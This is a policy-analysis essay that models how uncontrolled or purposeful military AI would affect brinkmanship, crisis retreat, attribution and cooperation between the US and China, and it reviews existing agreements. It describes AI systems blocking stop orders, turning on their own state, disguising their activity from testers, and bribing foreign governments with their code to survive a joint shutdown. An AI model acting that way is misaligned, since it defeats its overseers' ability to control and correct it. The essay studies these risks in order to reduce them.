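A state that cannot stop its own AI from attacking cannot fully reassure a rival by promising not to attack, even if the promise is sincere, because the promise does not bind the AI. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy could offer not to invade because the invasion force would move only on his orders. A president without that control could not have made the same pledge. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* takes the minority view that Kennedy's pledge alone would have been enough to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, without the secret offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

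Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise to spare a rival that backs down less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A government that tried to use an uncontrolled AI in brinkmanship would face an extreme form of it. To frighten its rival, the government would have to say that it could not restrain the system, but the rival would then conclude that backing down might not help. If the government said that it could restrain the system, the rival would expect it to do so before the danger became serious.

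Schelling's black box avoids the dilemma because its owner sets it to run only until the rival meets the demands, so the same mechanism provides both the threat and the promise. Johnson points out that once nobody can intervene in such a device, the machine controls de-escalation as well as escalation. The threat can still work if the machine's goals include stopping when the rival complies, but if it has acquired some other goal, the rival has no reason to expect that complying will stop it.

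A side that backs down can still be harmed, even when no one on the other side has separate aims. In 1940, a German commander threatened to have Rotterdam bombed unless the city surrendered, and he ordered his air force to prepare the raid to make the threat credible. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* treats this as a failure between a commander and his agents, which it leaves to later research. A purposeful AI could make such a delay last by blocking or evading each order to stop.

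A government could not easily use its reputation to make the promise credible again. According to Cebul and colleagues, a reputation for restraint works because it shows what a state intends, and because the state would lose something valuable by breaking its word. Neither helps much when the doubt is whether the government can stop the AI. The relevant record would be how the AI itself behaved at the end of earlier crises, and a new system would have no such record.

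### Pressing harder to make up for it

A coercer might try to compensate for a weak promise by making the threat larger. To calculate whether this would work, Schelling compares the threat to a watchdog. The more readily the dog bites intruders, the more readily it bites innocent passers-by. If the chance of harm is π when the target defies, it is απ when the target complies, where α measures how poorly the dog tells intruders from passers-by.

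Schelling counts the accidental bites only as a cost to the dog's owner, and he leaves the smallest effective threat unchanged. That is right if the accident would happen before the target had a chance to choose. If harm can also follow compliance, the target has to count it too. Putting π for r' and απ for r in the condition for quitting, the threat works only if

π > R / (1 - α + αR).

The table gives the results for a target with a resolve of 5%.

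| Risk after compliance, as a share of the risk after defiance (α) | Total risk needed to make the target give way | Risk both sides still run if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 25% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The coercer runs the risk in the last column even if everything goes to plan. If its own resolve is 10%, the threat is worth making only if that risk is below 10%, which requires α to be below about 69%. Above that, any threat large enough to move the target is too dangerous for the coercer. A state whose AI was somewhat unreliable could therefore still coerce a rival, at greater risk to itself, but not if its AI hardly responded to what the rival did.

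### Which side can retreat

Each state has its own residual risk, r, and the AI's aim can make the two values very different. Suppose a system in one state's forces aims to win a disputed island for that state and would keep trying even if its government conceded. If the rival concedes, the system has achieved its aim and stops, so the rival's residual risk is zero. If the system's own government concedes, the system fights on, leaving a 6% risk of disaster.

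Suppose both states have the same resolve, 5%, and face the same total risk, 9.6%. Backing down would remove all of that risk for the rival but only 3.8% for the system's principal. The rival therefore gives way, because the risk it can avoid exceeds its resolve, while the principal does not. Generals have deliberately sought this advantage by burning the bridges behind their own armies, but here the government may have gained it by mistake.

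This works only if the rival knows about the system and believes the island would satisfy it. An AI whose goal was to prolong the crisis would have no reason to stop when either side conceded, so r would be high for both.

The advantage also disappears if both states have systems that try to win, because neither government can then back down safely. With r at 6%, a state with a resolve of 5% will hold out against a rival that it expects to last up to eleven weeks, instead of five. Two such governments could stay in a crisis more than twice as long as they would with obedient forces, and run the extra risk throughout.

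Retreat can fail even when both governments have decided on it. Standing forces down makes a state easier to attack, so each government must judge whether the other's AI will obey an order to stand down. Suppose a state that stays on alert runs a 3% risk over the next month. If it stands down, it runs no risk if the rival's forces do the same, but a 10% risk if the rival's AI keeps them active. Standing down is then safer only if the state is more than 70% confident that the rival's system will obey. The state must also expect the rival to be that confident in the state's own system, or the rival will not stand down.

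Such confidence would be hard to provide. A government could show its rival how its command system works and let the rival watch a shutdown, but this would also show the rival how to attack the system. Signed orders and other technical proofs might persuade a state's own AI to stop, but they would not let the rival see that it had stopped.

### When the danger is greater for one side

In Powell's auction, both states run the same risk, but an AI might expose one of them to more. Suppose that both states have a resolve of 5%, the highest risk they will accept, and that quitting would end the danger. If holding out exposes the AI's principal to a risk of 8% and its rival to 3%, the principal quits and the rival does not. If the AI favours its own side and the figures are reversed, the rival quits instead.

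The principal's disadvantage depends on whether backing down lets it escape the risk from its AI. If the AI turned on it by using the emergency powers and confusion of the crisis, ending the crisis would take those away. But if the AI already had a lasting hold on the command network, conceding to the rival would do little to loosen it. If 5% of the 8% risk remained after quitting, quitting would remove only 3.2%. The principal would then stay in the crisis despite being the more exposed side.

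Retaliation also tends to even out the two states' risks. Suppose the AI of one state, the principal, has an 8% chance of launching an attack on the rival. If the rival always retaliates against the country whose weapons hit it, the principal also faces an 8% risk of being attacked. That risk would fall to 3% only if the rival held back in five cases out of eight. The same applies if the AI instead has an 8% chance of sabotaging its own state. If the principal blames the rival and strikes it in more than three cases out of eight, the rival's risk rises above 3%.

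Large differences are therefore more likely below the nuclear level, where an AI might black out cities or disable a warning network without provoking a launch. A state harmed this way could still lose the contest, because its government would be less able to follow events and would have more reason to fear a surprise attack.

If a state's own AI damaged its nuclear command system, a rival that discovered the weakness might press harder. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, in which officers, officials and academics from several countries handled a tense crisis. Many players who had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such a cyber weapon launched a nuclear attack. Damage from a state's own AI would create the same kind of weakness.

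A side with damaged forces would also have reason to hide the damage. But hiding it would make the balance of resolve less clear and a crisis more likely. A rival that didn't know about the damage might read a sudden concession as weakness of will and expect another next time.

Which kind of disloyalty is more likely depends on whether AI systems have stable aims. In the cases investigators have examined so far, the systems misbehaved to complete an assigned task. A military system that did this would endanger the state it serves mostly by pursuing its task too aggressively, as the Soviet gunners in Cuba did. The rival would be hit first, but retaliation would bring the two sides' risks closer together.

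A system with a stable aim of its own would have more reason to turn on its principal than on the rival, because the principal owns its hardware and can order engineers to shut it down, while the rival can threaten it only from a distance. Grok's choices in Fitoussi's test fit this pattern, but that was one model in an artificial story. For now, the evidence suggests that a zealous system is more likely, which makes it less likely that the principal would give way first.

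### If the remaining risk is small

Perhaps r would be too low to matter. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, most leaders are also unlikely to automate nuclear use. Tests of whether models obey orders to stop give some support to this optimism. If a system failed to stop 4% of the time, close to the highest overall rate in the ShutdownMod trials, and one failure in ten led to war, r would be 0.4%. Quitting would still remove 9.2% of the risk in the main example, so the state would quit.

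Rearranging the condition gives the largest residual risk at which a threat can still work, (r' - R)/(1 - R). For a target with a resolve of 5%, this is 4.8% when the total risk is 9.6%, and 26% when the total is 30%. Pauly reaches a similar conclusion from his cases, that targets accept a larger chance of unconditional harm to escape a worse threat. Of the 21 attempts he counts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes, 15 won some concession. Several of the coercers later broke their promises, including those to Libya and Ukraine, so the targets took a real risk by conceding.

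A small residual risk matters more in a close contest. If the rival will hold out for six weeks, the total risk is 5.9%, and a residual risk of 0.9% is enough to keep the 5% state from quitting. Small risks also add up across a military force. Thirteen independent systems with a residual risk of 0.4% each would have a combined risk of 5.1%, enough to undo the threat in the ten-week example.

Agreement about launch decisions doesn't cover every risk either. An AI system that routes messages or assesses intelligence could keep a crisis dangerous even without authority to launch weapons. If Horowitz is right that insecure nuclear states will be the most tempted to take risks with AI, the risk that remains after one side backs down should be lowest between two well-protected arsenals, and the assurance that backing down brings safety is most likely to fail in a crisis involving a smaller, less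 secure nuclear state.

### If the owner can switch the system off

A shutdown that works brings r back down. If the rival in the main example could stop its AI within a week after the state concedes, r would be 1%. Conceding would then remove 8.7%, and the threat would work again.

But a switch that the owner can use at any time brings back the problem Schelling set out to solve, because the target can wait, hoping that the owner will lose its nerve and turn the machine off. Schelling accepts that a side taking a risky action it can reverse does not automatically win, since it still has to outlast its opponent. He still thinks this is better than taking no action, which would have meant losing. A reliable switch would therefore restore brinkmanship as a contest of nerves, but not the stronger position of the black box's owner.

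A coercer would do best with a threat that automatically loses its force as soon as the target complies. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives an example from 2016, when Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union paid for their care. Once the money had been spent on housing the refugees in Turkey, his threat had less force.

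A military equivalent might be armed drones that could not travel beyond a disputed strait. Ships that withdrew would be out of reach, whatever the drones were trying to do. The promise would depend on fuel and distance, which the rival could check more easily than the drones' goals. This would not work for a system that could copy itself to other computers or send false messages from anywhere.

### If fear keeps crises from starting

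An AI that nobody can stop might still prevent crises. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Schwartz and Horowitz quote, the doomsday machine frightens the enemy because no human can interfere with it. An opponent who never starts a crisis doesn't have to care whether the machine would stop after a concession, as long as it stays inactive in peacetime.

Even a small risk from an AI could strongly discourage a state from starting a crisis. Suppose a state with the usual payoffs can keep the status quo, worth 0, or start a crisis and retreat at once if the rival stands firm. Without an AI, it starts the crisis if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will give way. If every crisis carries a 2% risk from an AI, it needs at least a 56% chance. Above an AI risk of 4.2%, it never starts a crisis, even if it is certain that the rival will give way.

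The danger would have this effect only if it were known, and a government would be reluctant to reveal that it had lost control of part of its forces. Fear would also not prevent crises that nobody chooses to start, such as the one that might have followed the boarding of the Chinese ship. It could also do harm in quieter times. When Schwartz and Horowitz compared automated threats with vague ones, members of the British public who read about automation saw Russia as more threatening, were more willing to raise military spending and were less willing to disarm.

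Fear of the AI may also protect the aggressor. A state could seize a small island overnight and leave its opponent to decide whether to begin a crisis over it. The AI would then deter the opponent. An opponent with a resolve of 5% would let the island go if it thought a crisis carried an AI risk of more than 5%, even if it was sure that the intruder would back down.

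## Would rival states join against a runaway AI or blame each other?

If an AI system were prolonging a crisis between two governments for its own ends, they could stop threatening each other and work together to shut it down. The players in Schelling's chess game have no such option, because their risk comes from the roll of a die. But each government might also mistake the system for the other's weapon, or recognise that it was acting for itself and still prefer to profit from the other's trouble.

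### What both states stand to lose

The case for cooperation comes mostly from work on peacetime competition over AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's illustration of that view, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other gets 0.

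Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a race would make several catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war and a takeover by misaligned AI, and that the winner would suffer too. Suppose this danger cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 (an invented figure). A state would then do better to hold back if it was at least 80% confident that the other would too. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible.

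Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping such systems under control. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

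That information gave neither side access to the other's weapons. Shutting down an AI system during a crisis would require much more trust. The system's owner might have to take part of its command network offline, tell its rival when it would be blind, and reveal which computers the system was using. The rival would have to hold back its forces just when it could gain most by using them.

The states' common interest also depends on how dangerous the AI is. Rendall and colleagues write about a superintelligence that might endanger everyone. An AI that had only taken over one state's communications would threaten that state first, and its rival might see this as good luck.

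### Accident, order or the AI's own initiative

A government attacked during a crisis must work out whether anyone intended the attack. With ordinary weapons, the main explanations are that it was an accident or that someone ordered it. An AI with its own aims adds a third possibility, which looks much like an ordered attack because both are competent and well timed. Even an outside agent of the kind Panda describes might look like a rival's tool. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has published a warning that, given the mistrust between major powers, governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

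Suppose an attack from the owner's network disables a warning station in the rival state. Before investigating, the rival puts the chance of an accident at 50%, an order from the owner at 30% and the AI's own initiative at 20%. It then finds that the attack hit the one station it could not do without. An attack ordered by the owner or chosen by the AI would hit that station 60% of the time, and an accidental one 2%. The table shows how the rival updates its estimates using Bayes' rule, first when it considers the target and then when the owner responds by taking its own network offline.

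| Explanation | At first | After considering the target | After the owner goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 50% | 3% | 7% |
| Order | 30% | 58% | 15% |
| The AI's initiative | 20% | 39% | 79% |

The choice of target nearly rules out an accident, but it is still one and a half times as likely that the government ordered the attack as that the AI acted on its own. A denial would not change this ratio if a government that had ordered the attack would be as likely to deny it as one that had not. Going offline is more convincing than a denial because it leaves the owner exposed. The last column assumes that a government would go offline 80% of the time if it had not ordered the attack and 10% of the time if it had.

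The rival's conclusion depends heavily on its initial beliefs. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. If the rival had initially put the probability that the AI acted on its own initiative at only 2% and the probability of an accident at 68%, the choice of target would have left it 88% sure that there had been an order.

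The owner also has reasons to claim falsely that it has lost control. The claim might spare it retaliation for an attack it had ordered, or persuade the rival to hold back its forces. In brinkmanship, the claim can itself serve as the threat, as Montcalm's warning about his allies did. The rival would know that the owner had reasons to lie but could not tell from outside its government whether the claim was true, much as only one side in Payne's games knew that an escalation was accidental.

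A rival could test the claim by offering help. A government that was bluffing would have to refuse, or accept and lose its threat. But a sincere government might also refuse, to keep the rival's engineers away from its command network. A smaller offer, such as a list of outside computers the system had contacted, would be a better test because a sincere government would have less reason to refuse it.

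Unlike a random fault, a purposeful AI could interfere with the investigation. It might choose the targets a general would have chosen, or delay the owner's explanation until the rival had responded. This would not take a superintelligence, since Claude Mythos 5 disguised some of its activity in AISI's tests.

### A game of joint shutdown

Two governments that agreed an AI had escaped control might still not cooperate. Suppose the system has spread from the owner's network into the rival's. To remove it, both states must take their networks offline for a day. If only one does, the system survives. Each state can help by going offline, or exploit the other's trouble by staying online and seizing the disputed prize if the other goes offline. The table gives one state's payoffs, with invented numbers.

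| This state's choice | The other state helps | The other state exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | -10 |
| Exploit | -1 or +2 | -8 |

Exploiting a helper wins the prize but leaves the AI loose. It is worth -1 to a state that fears the AI more than it wants the prize, and +2 to a state that wants the prize more. Let p be the chance that the other state helps. Helping is worth -10(1 - p). For a state that fears the AI more, exploiting is worth -p - 8(1 - p), so helping is at least as good when

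10p - 10 ≥ 7p - 8,

which means that p must be at least two-thirds.

For a state that wants the prize more, exploiting is worth 2p - 8(1 - p), or 10p - 8, where p is the chance that the other state helps. Helping is still worth 10p - 10, so exploiting is better by 2 whatever p is. Two such states would both exploit and end up with -8 each, when they could have had 0 each by both helping.

More generally, if a state that exploits a helper loses y, helping is best when p is at least 2/(2 + y). This threshold falls as y rises, so states that fear the AI more need less trust in each other. A state that expected to lose 8 by leaving the AI loose, for example, would need only 20% confidence that the other would help.

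The rival's confidence that the owner will help depends on what it thinks caused the attack. In one example, the rival fears the AI more than it wants the prize, and expects the owner to help unless the owner ordered the attack. Based on the target, the rival puts the chance that there was no order at 42%, so it exploits the situation. After the owner goes offline, the rival raises its estimate to 85% and helps.

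But the owner has to go offline first, exposing itself before it knows how the rival will respond. If the owner expects that both states will otherwise exploit, for a loss of 8, going offline is worth the risk when the rival is at least 20% likely to follow. So either state might start a joint shutdown even with little trust in the other, provided the other could see that it had really gone offline.

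An AI could try to survive by changing the states' payoffs. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. In the game, any bribe worth more than 1 to a state that feared the AI would make exploiting the better choice, however much it trusted the other state. But the state would have to believe an offer from a system it had just seen betray its owner. Gloor expects such offers to go to governments with little to lose, which might be more willing to take the risk.

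*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, that began with a similar emergency, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four sessions, participants acted as a committee of senior American security officials and recommended a response. The exercise simulated only one government's deliberations, so it could not show whether a rival government would help.

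### Threatening a project before it escapes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival powers deter each other from AI projects that could escape control or give one side a decisive advantage. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that pressed ahead could expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might otherwise accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

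A threat of sabotage is closer to ordinary deterrence than to a threat that leaves something to chance, because a government would have to decide to carry it out. So it has the credibility problem that Schelling tried to solve. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it saw that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

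Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, raises a more basic difficulty with deterring rivals from building superintelligence. A state has to tell its rival what not to do, but nobody can yet describe a future superintelligence well enough to say which step would bring punishment. If governments expect an enormous advantage from building one, no threat may be large enough to dissuade them. The proposal also assumes that everyone will know when a project has crossed the line, and that a country that builds such a system can quickly put it to military use. Lonergan accepts that threats against power supplies, data centres and access to chips might still have some influence, but considers it more realistic to deter particular military uses of AI than to deter its development.

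A threat against an AI project targets a government that can still choose to stop the project. Once the system is loose, its owner may want to stop it but be unable to. Punishing the owner then achieves nothing, unless the punishment happens to destroy the computers the system runs on. During a crisis, the rival would also have to attack a country that was already watching for an attack.

Preparing to sabotage a rival's AI projects could make it harder for states to act together later. A government that feared an attack on its data centres would hide them or spread them out, so its rival would know less about where a loose system might be running. It would also have a reason not to report an accident. Suppose that admitting it has lost control brings either help (worth 0) or an attack (worth -10), while keeping quiet carries a 30% chance of a disaster as bad as an attack (and so is worth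 -3). The government should then admit the problem only if it is at least 70% confident of getting help. A standing threat of sabotage would lower that confidence, unless the rival had also promised to spare a government that asked for help in time. Lonergan warns that such reassurance may fail if the state offering it might be unable to reverse decisions it has delegated to AI agents.

### What governments have agreed so far

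Existing agreements deal mostly with accidents and with machines that act without human approval. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons would prevent an automated launch on a false alarm if both countries kept to it. After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

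Requiring a human to approve every major attack would stop an AI from launching one on its own, but an AI with its own aims could still deceive the person who gives the order. The rule could also make an innocent government look guilty. If a state has promised to follow it, a rival has good reason to assume that the government ordered any attack.

Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An earlier article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model for such a channel. Before the hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a messenger to carry its telegrams to the Western Union office, and the ambassador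 could only hope that he would not stop on the way.

A fast communication channel would let a state that had lost control of its AI tell its rival before the rival retaliated. But the United States and China have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. The channel would also have to stay in regular use. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite an existing arrangement for maritime incidents to argue that the two countries can sustain such contacts if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both find the meetings useful.

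One proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would set up a voluntary channel for AI incidents, including loss of control, but leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other routes. This distinction is hard to apply because the rival may not know whether an act is hostile until it has heard and checked the explanation from the AI's owner. A purposeful AI might also forge or withhold an alert, so the channel would have to run on equipment the AI could not reach.

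Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. He thinks the notifications and exchanges of information under that earlier agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under his proposal, states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, and might notify each other when something went wrong. He points out that states would have difficulty showing that a software failure was an accident, and that nobody can tell how autonomous a system is by looking at it. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. States might also withhold details that could reveal their capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems.

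The most useful information for rivals facing a purposeful AI might be a record of how each other's systems normally behave. If a state had told its rival that a type of patrol drone never left a certain zone, and the drones had stayed there for years, a sudden departure would suggest that something was wrong, but it would not show whether the cause was a fault, an order or the AI's own initiative. An AI that did its damage by altering messages might give no such warning, because every drone could stay in its zone.

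Horowitz also directs Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In November 2026 it launched a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that China, the United States and the other nuclear powers might accept. The project starts from the weakness of older arms control, including the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on the capabilities of any one model, and that governments could refer to commercial testing standards in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes, because those standards are already partly public.

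Shared standards and better military procedures could reduce errors and catch careless systems. They would help less against a system that could tell when it was being tested, and hardly at all against an agent outside both states' forces, which no military would have tested. To stop such an agent, the two governments would need help from the companies whose computers it was using, possibly in countries that had signed neither agreement.
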